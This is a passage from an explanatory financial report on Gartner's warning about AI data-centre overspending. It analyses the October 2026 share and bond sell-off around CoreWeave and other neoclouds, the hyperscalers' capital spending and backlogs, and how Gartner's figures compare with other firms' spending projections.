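The closing figures for the hardware makers come from 金融界's *美股异动丨戴尔、慧与、NetApp盘前均跌逾3% 遭巴克莱下调评级* (2026), and those for CoreWeave, Nebius and Oracle come from 观点新媒体. CoreWeave closed at $65.78, which Traderzeitung's *Druck am Anleihemarkt setzt CoreWeave unter Zugzwang!* (2026) also reports. Investors traded 107 million CoreWeave shares, about 3.6 times the daily average of the previous three months.

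观点新媒体 adds that Korean AI computing and data centre shares fell sharply, but gives neither figures nor a date. Regular trading in Seoul ends at 2.30am New York time, so a fall there on 14 October would have come before the Barclays report moved any American shares. A fall on 15 October could have been a reaction to everything that happened on Wall Street the day before. The Korean fall therefore can't help to identify a cause.

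### The following weeks

CoreWeave's shares were down another 6% before the market opened on 15 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report. The three companies Barclays had downgraded each lost more than 3% in the same early trading. On the afternoon of 16 October the Nasdaq was down 2.4%, and CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) named neoclouds among the companies hit hardest. The Nasdaq fell another 2.6% on 22 October, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). By noon on 30 October CoreWeave was at $54.34, 17% below its 14 October close.

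The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, four times as much as on the day of Gartner's release. Altoona Mirror's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to companies that build AI data centres. The day before, the index had had its best day in three months. AI shares were still swinging on 25 November, when American stocks recovered most of their steep early losses, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

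### Barclays on the hardware makers

Barclays downgraded the shares because they had risen a great deal and because its analysts didn't yet see a "meaningful AI inflection" in ordinary businesses' spending. Kobie (2026), in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*, reported that Dell's shares had more than quadrupled within a year. Investors who pay a price like that are counting on years of strong growth, so doubts about when businesses will buy AI equipment can make the price fall sharply even if nobody doubts that they eventually will.

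The analysts estimated that businesses were spending only 5% of their technology budgets on AI. They attributed the hardware makers' strong sales more to expensive memory chips than to demand for AI. For example, if a server sells for $10,000, including $3,000 for memory, and memory doubles in price, a maker that passes on the cost will charge $13,000. Its revenue rises by 30% even if it sells the same number of servers. That revenue will fall when memory gets cheaper, which will disappoint investors who took the rise for an AI boom.

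Barclays and Gartner both doubt that customers are buying enough AI. *AI硬件神话遇冷？* (智通财经, 2026), a report on the sell-off, describes a fear that fits either firm's argument, that business spending on AI would be too low to support the construction boom. But Barclays was writing about companies that sell equipment, and Gartner about companies that own it and need to earn a return on it by 2030. The 5% figure can also be read hopefully, because it leaves businesses plenty of room to spend more.

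The downgrade explains the fall in Dell's shares well. Dell was already down 8% two hours after the market opened, twice as much as Super Micro, and the bad news was specifically about Dell. The downgrade explains much less of CoreWeave's fall. CoreWeave rents computing power mostly to AI labs and hyperscalers, so it wouldn't directly lose business if an insurance company put off replacing its servers. Some investors may have sold both simply because both were AI shares.

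### How the bond market priced a CoreWeave default

A bond pays fixed interest and returns the amount borrowed on a set date. Its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price if the company pays everything it owes. When investors fear it won't, they pay less for the bond, and the yield rises. A five-year $100 bond that pays 9% interest sells for $100 when investors want a 9% yield, but for about $80 when they want 15%.

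Phillips and Peck reported yields of more than 15% on CoreWeave's bonds on 14 October. By the next morning, Reuters was reporting a yield above 16% on the bonds due in 2031. American government bonds yielded about 5%, so investors wanted about ten percentage points more to lend to CoreWeave than to the government. Part of this extra yield covers the defaults investors expect, and part compensates them for the risk of being wrong and the difficulty of selling the bonds in a bad market.

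High yields on CoreWeave's old bonds show roughly what it would have to offer on new unsecured bonds, though they don't increase the interest it already pays. At 16%, each new billion dollars would cost $160 million a year, compared with $91 million at the 9.12% on its loan backed by customer contracts. Shareholders are paid after lenders, so the higher interest is a good reason for them to sell when bondholders do. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data firm PitchBook, told Axios that investors took "a dim view" of borrowing that companies would have to refinance at such rates.

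A credit default swap is a form of insurance against default. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if the company fails to pay its debts. Reuters put the price for CoreWeave at around 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured debt a year, so it cost $1 million a year to insure $10 million. The chance of default follows from the price only if one assumes how much lenders would lose:

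*yearly default rate = yearly fee ÷ share of the debt lost in a default*

*chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−5 × yearly default rate)*

If lenders would lose half their money in a default, a fee of 10% breaks even at a default rate of 20% a year. The chance of default within five years is then 63%, which matches Reuters's figure. Other assumptions about the loss give quite different results from the same fee.

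| Share of the debt that lenders would recover | Yearly default rate | Chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 57% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 60% | 25% | 71% |

Even the lowest of these figures is probably higher than what investors expected. Sellers of this insurance charge extra because they can lose heavily in a bad year, and the formula counts some of that extra charge as default risk. The trend is more reliable than the level. Reuters reported an implied chance of default of about 30% a year earlier, which would correspond to a fee of about 3.6%, again assuming that lenders lost half their money. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt had therefore nearly tripled in a year, most of which came before Gartner's warning.

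The five-year period runs to 2031, so it covers all of the time in Gartner's prediction about neoclouds. The swap price still doesn't show how likely investors think that prediction is, because a takeover by a stronger company would end CoreWeave's independence but make its bonds safer.

### An event study for CoreWeave

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They first look at several months of ordinary trading to find out how the share usually moves with the market. Then they subtract the return that the market's move would lead them to expect on the day of the news:

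*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and β is how many percentage points the share usually moves for each point the market moves. Over one day, α is small enough to set to zero. CoreWeave's β in the table below is an assumption, and a value of 2 or more is reasonable for a young company with a lot of debt.

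| Compared with | Its return on 14 October | Assumed β | Expected return for CoreWeave | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.1% | 1 | −1.1% | −14.4% |
| S&P 500 | −1.1% | 2 | −2.2% | −13.3% |
| S&P 500 | −1.1% | 3 | −3.3% | −12.2% |
| Nasdaq composite | −1.9% | 2 | −3.8% | −11.7% |
| Nebius | −10.1% | 1 | −10.1% | −5.4% |

On any sensible assumption, therefore, the market's fall explains only a small part of CoreWeave's. If CoreWeave's abnormal return typically varies by five percentage points a day (a high figure, but the share was very volatile), a return of −13.3% is 2.7 times the usual variation, so something unusual happened to CoreWeave that day.

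These figures may be too small. The Associated Press reported that AI shares dragged the market down more than any others, so bad news about AI was part of why the indexes fell. Subtracting the market's return therefore removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure.

CoreWeave's shares fell 5.4 percentage points more than Nebius's. Comparing the two removes the effect of whatever hit both companies, such as fear of higher interest rates. It would also remove most of any effect of Gartner's prediction, which was about neoclouds in general. The selling of CoreWeave's bonds is a more obvious explanation for the gap than a forecast about the whole industry. Gartner's warning could still have hurt CoreWeave more than Nebius if investors thought CoreWeave's debts made it more vulnerable.

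### Several causes on one day

An event study measures the effect of a day. It can attribute that effect to one event only if nothing else of importance happened, and on 14 October CoreWeave's abnormal return was the sum of at least four effects:

*−13.3% = inflation and interest rates + Barclays + CoreWeave's bonds + Gartner*

One number can't determine four unknowns, so the equation fits equally well whether the bonds account for ten percentage points and Gartner for one, or the reverse. A more precise β wouldn't help, because it would change only the total.

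Gartner's release can't have started the fall in CoreWeave's bonds, which began a day earlier, or the fall in semiconductor shares, which began a week earlier, but it could have made either of them worse. There is a small chance that some investors had read Gartner's research note before the public release, in which case part of its effect would have come before 14 October.

Interest rates alone can't explain the fall either. Yields on long-term government bonds rose sharply in the morning but fell back by the evening, apparently because frightened investors moved their money into government debt. If rates had been the only cause, CoreWeave's shares should have recovered in the afternoon, but they closed down 15.5%. Worries about AI and about CoreWeave itself probably explain a good deal of that drop.

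Reporters who looked for a cause didn't settle on Gartner. Phillips and Peck called the cause "tough to pinpoint" and suggested interest rates as a possibility, while the Associated Press report on the day's indexes blamed inflation. Neither report mentioned Gartner. Kobie came closest to giving Gartner a role. She wrote that the hardware makers' shares fell after the Barclays report and that Gartner issued its warning "at the same time", which is accurate and leaves the cause open. Journalists can miss what traders react to, so this coverage is only weak evidence against the idea that investors were all talking about the $3.5 trillion.

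### The falls of 8 and 30 October

CoreWeave also fell sharply on days without a Gartner warning. On 8 October, six days before the release, its shares were down 7% by early afternoon. *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* (Moadel, 2026) attributed the fall to borrowing costs, because the companies that had borrowed most for AI were falling several times as much as a fund of cloud computing shares. On 30 October CoreWeave was down 11% around noon. *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (Moadel, 2026) attributed this to spending news from Microsoft and Alphabet, which made investors wonder how much computing the hyperscalers would keep renting.

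| | 8 October, 1.45pm | 14 October, close | 30 October, 12.06pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −7% | −15.5% | −11% |
| Nebius | −6% | −10.1% | −9% |
| CoreWeave's extra loss, in percentage points | 1 | 5.4 | 2 |
| CoreWeave's share price | $81.94 | $65.78 | $54.34 |
| Main reason given | Borrowing costs | Disputed | Hyperscalers' spending |

Two of the columns are midday snapshots, so the full-day falls may have been larger or smaller, but they still show that a neocloud could lose between 6% and 11% in a few hours on other news. Similar falls had occurred on 29 July, when 24/7 Wall St. ran a headline about Nebius falling 10% and CoreWeave 9% as the cost of insuring their debts rose. Nebius fell about as much that day as on the day of Gartner's release.

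CoreWeave's shares had already lost about $10 between 7 October and the release of the warning on 14 October, and they lost another $12 that day. Their price of $81.94 after a 7% fall on 8 October implies a close of about $88 the day before, and the 15.46% fall on 14 October implies a close of $77.81 on 13 October.

Nebius gives the best rough test of Gartner's effect, because it is a neocloud and the trouble with CoreWeave's bonds concerned it less directly. If Nebius usually moves twice as much as the Nasdaq, its abnormal return was about −6.3% on 14 October and about −4% on 8 October, when a fund that follows the hundred largest Nasdaq companies was down 1%. By this comparison, Gartner's warning explains at most the difference of about two percentage points, and some of that may be due to the Barclays report or to fear that spread from CoreWeave. Nebius's price could easily move that much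 on a day with no news.

Share prices therefore don't support the claim that Gartner's release caused the sell-off, which may have owed a little to the release or nothing at all. Investors shared much of Gartner's worry, since they sold shares in companies that had borrowed a lot for AI more heavily than other shares, but they had started doing so a week before Gartner published. The gap between AI spending and revenue was also well known by then.

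Trading records show share prices second by second, and Gartner knows exactly when it issued the release, so comparing the two could still reveal an effect. If CoreWeave, Nebius and Oracle all dropped within minutes of the release, while Dell and government bond prices hardly moved, Gartner would be the most likely cause of that part of the fall.

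## How the companies building the data centres answered

The large companies that build, supply or rent AI data centres, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, do not seem to have replied to Gartner by name. CoreWeave's statement about lenders was a reply to Elon Musk. A listed company that disputes one outside forecast invites questions about all the others, so their silence isn't a sign that Gartner is right.

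Two weeks after the warning, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon published their results for July to September, and their executives defended the spending at length. Their arguments are relevant to Gartner's, but the companies had been making them for some time. Three months before the warning, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), attributed Google's cloud growth to strong demand for AI infrastructure. A year before the warning, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said of computing capacity, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend."

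### Results for July to September

Amazon's capex and its outlook for 2027 in the table below come from 鲍奕龙's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), and its cloud sales and cash flow from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The Alphabet column relies mainly on Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), and the Microsoft column on Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026) and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's call with analysts. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it pays for buildings and equipment.

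| | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, July to September | $75.9 billion | $51.4 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Capex planned for 2026 | About $220 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | About $170 billion |
| Outlook for 2027 | "Significantly" more | About $300 billion or more | Faster spending from January to June |
| Cloud revenue in the quarter | $46.0 billion | $30.7 billion | $33.2 billion (Azure) |
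| Growth on a year earlier | 39% | 103% | 48% |
| Free cash flow in the quarter | Not comparable | −$9.1 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Free cash flow over twelve months | −$42.4 billion | $19.7 billion | Not comparable |

D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion pays for robots and satellites as well as AI. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, planned in February to spend $200 billion, and raised that figure in July. Meta, which published its results a week before Amazon, expects to spend as much as $145 billion in 2026, and Herrera reports that its quarterly free cash flow had turned negative.

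Alphabet now funds part of its construction by selling shares and borrowing. It raised $84.8 billion from share sales in June, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, and in the third quarter it issued $28.7 billion of notes and another $12.4 billion of shares. Some of the cash shortage may be temporary. Rijo calculates that changes in items such as unpaid bills, taxes and inventory lowered Alphabet's operating cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with a year earlier. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion in the quarter. But Alphabet's plan for 2026 requires even higher spending in the fourth quarter, which would use up that $12 billion.

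A company pays for a data centre before the data centre earns anything, so negative cash flow doesn't show that the investment is bad. A better test is whether the new equipment earns Gartner's 12%, which can be roughly estimated from Amazon's accounts. Xinhua reports that quarterly operating income at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year. That increase is worth about $25 billion a year, or $20 billion after tax at 21%. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) gives the cash-flow figures needed to calculate what Amazon spent.

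| Spending that produced the extra income | Amount | Extra yearly income as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $211 billion | 9% |
| Twelve months to September 2025 | $116 billion | 17% |

The correct estimate of Amazon's return depends on how long its equipment takes to start earning. The return looks too low because the spending includes warehouses, and too high because some of the extra income would have come without AI. Most of the equipment is also new, and chips earn the most when they are new. Amazon may well be earning more than the 12% hurdle rate while computing is scarce. Gartner's forecast covers all owners together through 2030, so one company's strong results in 2026 can't refute it.

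### The delay at Microsoft and the increase at Alphabet

Microsoft unsettled investors by spending $45.2 billion on capex, less than the $50.7 billion that analysts had expected, according to Cailianshe's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). The shortfall contributed to the fall in neocloud shares that Moadel reported, because traders feared that Microsoft was cutting back.

Hood gave a different reason, which was that suppliers had been late in delivering some of the computing capacity they had agreed to provide to Microsoft. According to AlphaSense's summary, the late contracts were for "third-party GPU-as-a-service", which neoclouds sell, and Microsoft now expects delivery between January and June 2027. Investors sold neocloud shares because they feared Microsoft wanted less from neoclouds, but by Microsoft's account it was still waiting for capacity that such suppliers had promised. Late delivery is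 also bad for a neocloud, which has to pay interest while it waits for the rent.

The numbers fit Hood's explanation. Microsoft had earlier expected to spend $175 billion in the year, according to Cailianshe, and Hood now expects about $170 billion for 2026. If both figures cover the calendar year, the $5 billion reduction nearly matches the quarter's shortfall against analysts' forecasts. Microsoft also expects to spend more than $50 billion from October to December. This looks like a delay, and the first half of 2027 will show whether the money is spent.

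Alphabet's third-quarter capex was also below expectations, at $51.4 billion instead of $55.1 billion, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *Alphabet财报* (2026). But Alphabet kept its full-year plan. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so Rijo calculates that it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, 23% to 42% more than in the third. For 2027, Gerut puts capex at $300 billion and 凤凰AI研究院 puts it above $300 billion. That figure is less firm than the 2026 plan, because Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, put off the details until the next results.

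Investors disliked how Alphabet was paying for the increase. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, called it "a 'how do we pay for it' problem". Alphabet's profits also hardly reflect the cost of the new assets yet. It charged $8.4 billion of depreciation in the quarter, about a sixth of the $51.4 billion it spent on new buildings and equipment. If 60% of that spending went on assets that last six years and the rest on assets that last twenty, it will add about $1.5 billion to quarterly depreciation, and each further quarter of similar spending will add about as much again.

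Amazon attracted less attention because it left its 2026 spending plan unchanged at $220 billion, though the plan looks odd given what it has already spent. Amazon spent about $211 billion in the twelve months to September. Based on its 2025 spending, probably about $40 billion of that fell in the last quarter of 2025, which means it had spent about $170 billion of the planned amount by the end of September. That leaves about $50 billion for the fourth quarter, a third less than it spent in the previous quarter. Either an unusual number of bills fell due in the summer or Amazon will exceed its plan.

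### Demand exceeds supply

All three companies say they could sell more computing if they had it. Hood told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and "customers are gobbling it up", D'Innocenzio reports. Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, spoke of extraordinary demand from AI labs, financial firms and other businesses.

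Sustained demand of this kind could disprove Gartner's most important premise, that data centre owners will receive at most $3.6 trillion through 2030, but only if it exceeds the demand Gartner already assumes. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took in about $110 billion in the quarter, 56% more than a year earlier. The next table uses Gartner's figures for 2025 and 2026 and different growth rates for later years, on the assumption that owners get 30% of AI revenue.

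| Yearly growth after 2026 | Owners' revenue in 2030 | Owners' revenue through 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, about what Amazon forecasts for AWS | $1.3 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
| 56%, the recent growth of the three clouds | $2.1 trillion | $5.4 trillion |
| 84% | $4.0 trillion | $8.6 trillion |

Amazon's forecast is close to Gartner's. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If all data centre owners grew that fast until 2030, their revenue would only slightly exceed Gartner's maximum. Growth of 56% a year would nearly produce the $5.5 trillion that owners need to earn 12% a year on equipment that lasts six years. But that growth would have to continue for four more years, from a much higher base and with no more construction than Gartner expects. This is hard to believe, since the companies say they are already short of capacity. To meet Gartner's requirement of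 $8.5 trillion, revenue would have to grow by about 84% a year.

Cloud revenue also includes ordinary storage and databases, so the AI part is probably growing faster than 56%. That makes the first year or two look better for the companies than it does in the table, but it is weak evidence about 2029.

The shortage has lasted longer than Microsoft expected. Directions on Microsoft reported that in the summer of 2025 Hood thought it would ease in the financial year to June 2026, but by October 2025 she no longer did. People who predicted an early glut have so far been wrong. There is also some evidence that ordinary businesses are paying for AI by use. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of customers consuming paid credits for Microsoft's Copilot assistant grew by more than 75% in one quarter, but does not give the starting number.

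A shortage reflects what customers want at today's prices with the money they have today, and some of them got that money from investors. If an AI lab could no longer raise money, its orders would disappear all at once. Customers in the queue would take the capacity it gave up, which would hide the loss for a while. If several labs stopped ordering at the same time, there might not be enough waiting customers to take all the capacity.

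### Customers have already signed

Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports a contracted backlog of $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier. 鲍奕龙 reports a backlog of $578 billion at AWS, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The two backlogs total $1.26 trillion, or about 35% of the revenue that Gartner expects all owners to receive.

These contracts make part of Gartner's forecast more secure but do not show that the forecast is too low. Backlogs could refute the $3.6 trillion maximum only if signed AI contracts across the industry for the years to 2030 came to more than that. Microsoft's figure also covers office software and other products, and some of the contracts at both companies may run beyond 2030. The backlog matters more for write-downs, because contracted rent counts as expected cash in an impairment test. An owner with long contracts can therefore pass the test even when the market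 price of computing has collapsed.

That protection depends on how reliable the customers are. AlphaSense reports that Microsoft expects to turn about 30% of its backlog into revenue within twelve months, and that this part has grown by 29% in a year. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* gives the total backlog a year earlier as $392 billion, which lets readers separate the part due within twelve months from the rest.

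| Microsoft's backlog | September 2025 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due within twelve months | About $157 billion | About $203 billion | 29% |
| Due later | About $235 billion | About $474 billion | 102% |
| Total | $392 billion | $677 billion | 73% |

Most of the growth is therefore in money that customers will owe after September 2027. Microsoft's new bookings were 12% lower than in the same quarter of 2025, when it signed some very large Azure contracts. When an analyst asked in October 2025 how few customers accounted for the backlog, Hood answered that it covered "customers of all sizes", but did not say how much of the total the largest ones owed.

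Anthropic is one such customer. According to Herrera, its IPO prospectus shows that it has committed to paying Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, or nearly $7 billion a year, whether it uses the computing or not. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Fortune noted in an article Herrera links to. The contract shifts the risk of weak AI demand from Microsoft to Anthropic, unless demand is so weak that Anthropic cannot pay.

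The invented neocloud's servers passed the American test because they would bring in $63 million over three years, more than their carrying amount of $60 million. Suppose all of that money comes from one customer, which goes bankrupt, and its replacement brings in 30% less, or $14.7 million a year. The three-year total drops to $44 million, and the servers fail the test. A buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay about $35 million for them, so the company writes off $25 million even though the chips haven't changed.

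A hyperscaler might avoid that write-down by testing the servers for impairment together with stronger assets, but it could also lose money on its investments in AI labs. Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in labs that are also their customers. Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic. If a lab failed, its backer would lose both the lab's payments for computing and the value of the stake in the same year.

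### Moving equipment to other work

Nadella called Microsoft's equipment "fungible" in October 2025, meaning that it can do one job as well as another. A cluster that trains a model for one customer this year can run Copilot the next. This would defeat a different part of Gartner's argument, that poor returns on AI data centres lead to write-downs, because the owner could find other work for the equipment after its first customer left.

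Microsoft has already reassigned some chips to Foundry, its service for building AI applications. Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year, and AlphaSense attributes part of that growth to the reassigned chips. The ability to move chips between uses also strengthens the case for testing a whole fleet together for impairment, which makes a write-down less likely even if the fleet earns no more.

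The argument holds up well if one customer leaves, but it is weak if AI demand falls everywhere, because the other jobs for AI chips would be AI jobs too. Ordinary processors could still run websites and databases, and buildings and grid connections could be reused. But Microsoft has been putting a smaller share of its capex into long-lived assets. According to Cailianshe, about 75% of its capex in the quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier and about two-thirds in the three quarters in between.

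This shift gets computing to customers quickly, which makes sense in a shortage, but it also raises yearly depreciation per dollar spent. If short-lived assets are depreciated over six years and the rest over twenty, $100 billion of capex adds $10.8 billion a year in depreciation when half of it is short-lived, and $13.8 billion when three-quarters is. The owner has to cover that 27% increase from rents, and has less left to reuse if the rents don't come.

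More efficient software has a similar double effect. Microsoft said it had raised the amount of work its machines do for Copilot by more than 50% in one quarter, which is equivalent to new capacity at almost no cost. But if every owner does the same, the shortage will end sooner and rents will fall.

### Whether building too little is the greater risk

Jassy mainly argued that Amazon had to invest in AI to stay ahead. 鲍奕龙 reports that Jassy also called AI the biggest technological change of our lifetimes and promised that Amazon could afford the investment. Jassy expects AWS's yearly revenue to exceed $1 trillion within five to ten years.

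This doesn't dispute any of Gartner's revenue figures, but it challenges the idea that 12% by the end of the decade is the right test. From the present rate of $184 billion a year, AWS would need to grow by about 40% a year to reach $1 trillion in five years, in 2031, or by about 18% a year to reach it in ten, in 2036. Both dates fall after 2030, so Jassy could be right about the trillion even if Gartner is right that revenue through 2030 won't provide the return.

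An invented case makes it easier to judge the claim about relative risk. Suppose a company can add $100 billion of data centres. If demand is strong, they will be worth $60 billion more to it than they cost, and if demand is weak, $40 billion less. Waiting gains and loses nothing. With *G* for the gain and *L* for the loss, the company should build if

*probability of strong demand > L ÷ (G + L)*

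which here is 40%. An executive who thinks the chances are even should build, and would be right that holding back is the worse bet.

But part of that $60 billion may come from customers the company wins from rivals or would otherwise lose to them. If half of it does, the industry gains only $30 billion when demand is strong, and building is profitable for the industry only if the probability of strong demand is above 57%. If that probability is 50%, every company builds, but the industry loses money on average. Jassy can therefore be right about Amazon while Gartner is right about AI providers in general. His argument even gives a reason to expect the overbuilding that Gartner warns of.

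If customers can't pay and the loss grows from $40 billion to $70 billion, the company itself should build only if it sees at least a 54% chance of strong demand. A hyperscaler would still survive the mistake. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash in the twelve months to September, 29% more than a year earlier. If it halved its capital spending and its operating cash flow held up, its free cash flow would rise from −$42 billion to about $63 billion. A neocloud with a loan to repay can't recover by stopping construction.

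A company can build some capacity without committing to all of it. It can secure land and electricity, which takes years, and put off buying chips, which take much less time to install and lose value fastest. It can also turn customers away. Nadella said in October 2025 that Microsoft had refused some business and that he felt better the day after each refusal, CRN Asia reported. He evidently thought some capacity was not worth building even during a shortage.

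### Whether spending keeps to Gartner's pace

The "current pace" in Gartner's condition means spending growth of a little under 20% a year. The October guidance for 2027 matches that pace and may exceed it.

Microsoft expects to spend just over $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend more than $200 billion in 2027, about 18% more than in 2026, and it has said that spending will accelerate. Alphabet's planned spending for the same quarter would come to between $252 billion and $292 billion over a full year, compared with about $200 billion in 2026. Alphabet would therefore need to increase its quarterly spending only a little further to reach the $300 billion reported for 2027.

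Together with Amazon and Meta, these companies plan to spend about $735 billion in 2026. If Alphabet spends $300 billion in 2027, the other three need to raise their total by only about 6% for the four companies' combined spending to grow by 18%. Amazon has promised a significant increase, so the three will probably exceed 6%. The four companies' capital spending makes up most of the nearly $1 trillion that Gartner expects AI providers to spend in 2026, though it doesn't exactly match Gartner's definition of AI infrastructure.

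The rest, perhaps $265 billion, comes from neoclouds and other owners, some of whom were struggling to borrow. If this group cut its spending by a quarter in 2027, the four large companies would have to spend a third more than in 2026 to meet Gartner's projected total. An increase of that size is possible under the October guidance, and it would concentrate the exposure in the companies best able to bear it.

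Stopping may also be harder than the word "planned" suggests. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, some of which run past 2031. Not all of them are necessarily for AI, but a company with commitments that large can't drop its plans as freely as one that has only published a forecast. The three companies' October capex guidance ends with 2027, so there is still none to compare with Gartner's path for 2028 to 2030, when about $4.8 trillion of the $6 trillion would be spent.

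## How the warning compares with other spending projections

The companies' own guidance ends with 2027, so spending figures for 2028 to 2030 have to come from outside forecasts. Software Strategies Blog's *AI infrastructure spending forecasts compared* (2026) compares figures from twelve firms and is the source of most of the non-Gartner numbers below. Its author works for the software company Dassault Systèmes and takes part in briefings with IDC, one of the twelve, though IDC had no role in the comparison.

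### What the headline figures measure

The American bank Citi expects AI-related capital spending of $3.8 trillion in 2030. That is almost twice the comparable Gartner figure, which Hong reported from the research note as nearly $2 trillion a year. Gartner's $3.5 trillion is close to Citi's number, but it measures the exposure that owners will have built up by the end of 2030 after years of buying, not spending in a single year.

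Headline figures cover different numbers of years, and some include all data centres while others include only those for AI. In April 2025 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that data centres would need $6.7 trillion of investment through 2030, of which $5.2 trillion was for AI.

Some forecasts count what AI providers invest, and others count what everyone spends on AI. Gartner's total for AI spending includes consultants' fees, software, and phones that run AI. It also counts some hardware twice. If a manufacturer buys a chip for $30,000, puts it in a server, and sells the server to a data centre's owner for $40,000, Gartner records $70,000 of AI spending.

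A figure in trillions may refer to expected spending, the revenue needed to justify that spending, or the value owners could lose. Bain's $6 trillion is the annual revenue AI would need to bring in by 2031, not a forecast of data-centre spending.

The table compares the main spending projections. IDC and Dell'Oro are market research firms, JLL is a property company, and Morgan Stanley is an investment bank.

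| Publisher | Date | What it measures | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | July 2026 | Servers and storage for AI | 2030 | $1.21 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | By October 2026 | All capex of five American hyperscalers | 2028 | $1.4 trillion |
| Bain | 2026 | AI infrastructure | 2031 | $1.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs Global Institute | By October 2026 | AI capex, as a scenario | 2031 | $1.6 trillion |
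| Gartner | October 2026 | AI capex | 2030 | Nearly $2 trillion |
| Gartner | September 2026 | Data centre equipment, for AI and other uses | 2030 | $2.16 trillion |
| Dell'Oro | August 2026 | All data centre capex | 2030 | More than $3 trillion |
| Citi | September 2026 | AI-related capex | 2030 | $3.8 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | Undated | All data centre capex | 2025–2028 | $2.9 trillion |
| JLL | Undated | Data centre property, fitting out and debt | 2026–2030 | Up to $3 trillion |
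| McKinsey | April 2025 | All data centre capex | Through 2030 | $6.7 trillion |
| Gartner | October 2026 | AI capex | 2025–2030 | $7.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs Global Institute | By October 2026 | AI capex, as a scenario | 2026–2031 | $7.6 trillion |
| Gartner | September 2026 | Data centre equipment, for AI and other uses | 2026–2030 | $8.07 trillion |
| Citi | March 2026 | AI-related capex | 2026–2030 | $8.9 trillion |

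### Where Gartner's $2 trillion falls

Gartner's yearly figure for 2030 is in the lower half of the range from IDC's $1.21 trillion to Citi's $3.8 trillion. Software Strategies Blog attributes most of that range to differences in what the firms count. This explains the gap between IDC and Gartner well, because IDC leaves out networks, power and buildings. If servers make up about 60% of AI capital spending, Gartner's figure includes nearly $1.2 trillion for servers, close to what IDC expects for AI servers and storage together.

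Gartner and Citi both start from about $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2026, but they disagree about how much companies will build after that. Citi expects spending to grow by about 40% a year, and Gartner by a little under 20%. At Citi's rate, spending would rise steadily from $1 trillion to $3.8 trillion and total about $10.9 trillion over the five years, so Citi's March total of $8.9 trillion is probably out of date.

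Electricity forecasts give some reason to doubt Citi's projection. Citi expects 93 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI from 2026 through 2028, while JLL expects data centres of every kind to add about 97 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030. The two firms may define capacity differently, but Citi appears to expect almost as much new capacity for AI in three years as JLL expects for all data centres in five. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, calculates that by 2033 energy constraints will leave US capacity 63 gigawatts below the level implied by AI chip shipments.

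Gartner's warning applies only if spending continues at its current pace, and a shortage of electricity could prevent that even if customers were eager to pay. Owners of working data centres could then charge higher rents and would be less likely to write anything down, while chips that owners couldn't plug in would lose value in storage.

Goldman's scenario and Bain's estimate are both lower than Gartner's, even though they are for a year later. Goldman's scenario implies about $6 trillion of spending from 2026 through 2030, compared with about $7 trillion in Gartner's forecast. With Goldman's lower spending and Gartner's other assumptions, the revenue gap would still be nearly $4 trillion. So the warning doesn't depend on an unusually high spending forecast, and anyone disputing Gartner's spending numbers would have to show that nearly every other firm is wrong too.

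### Gartner's own forecasts of AI spending

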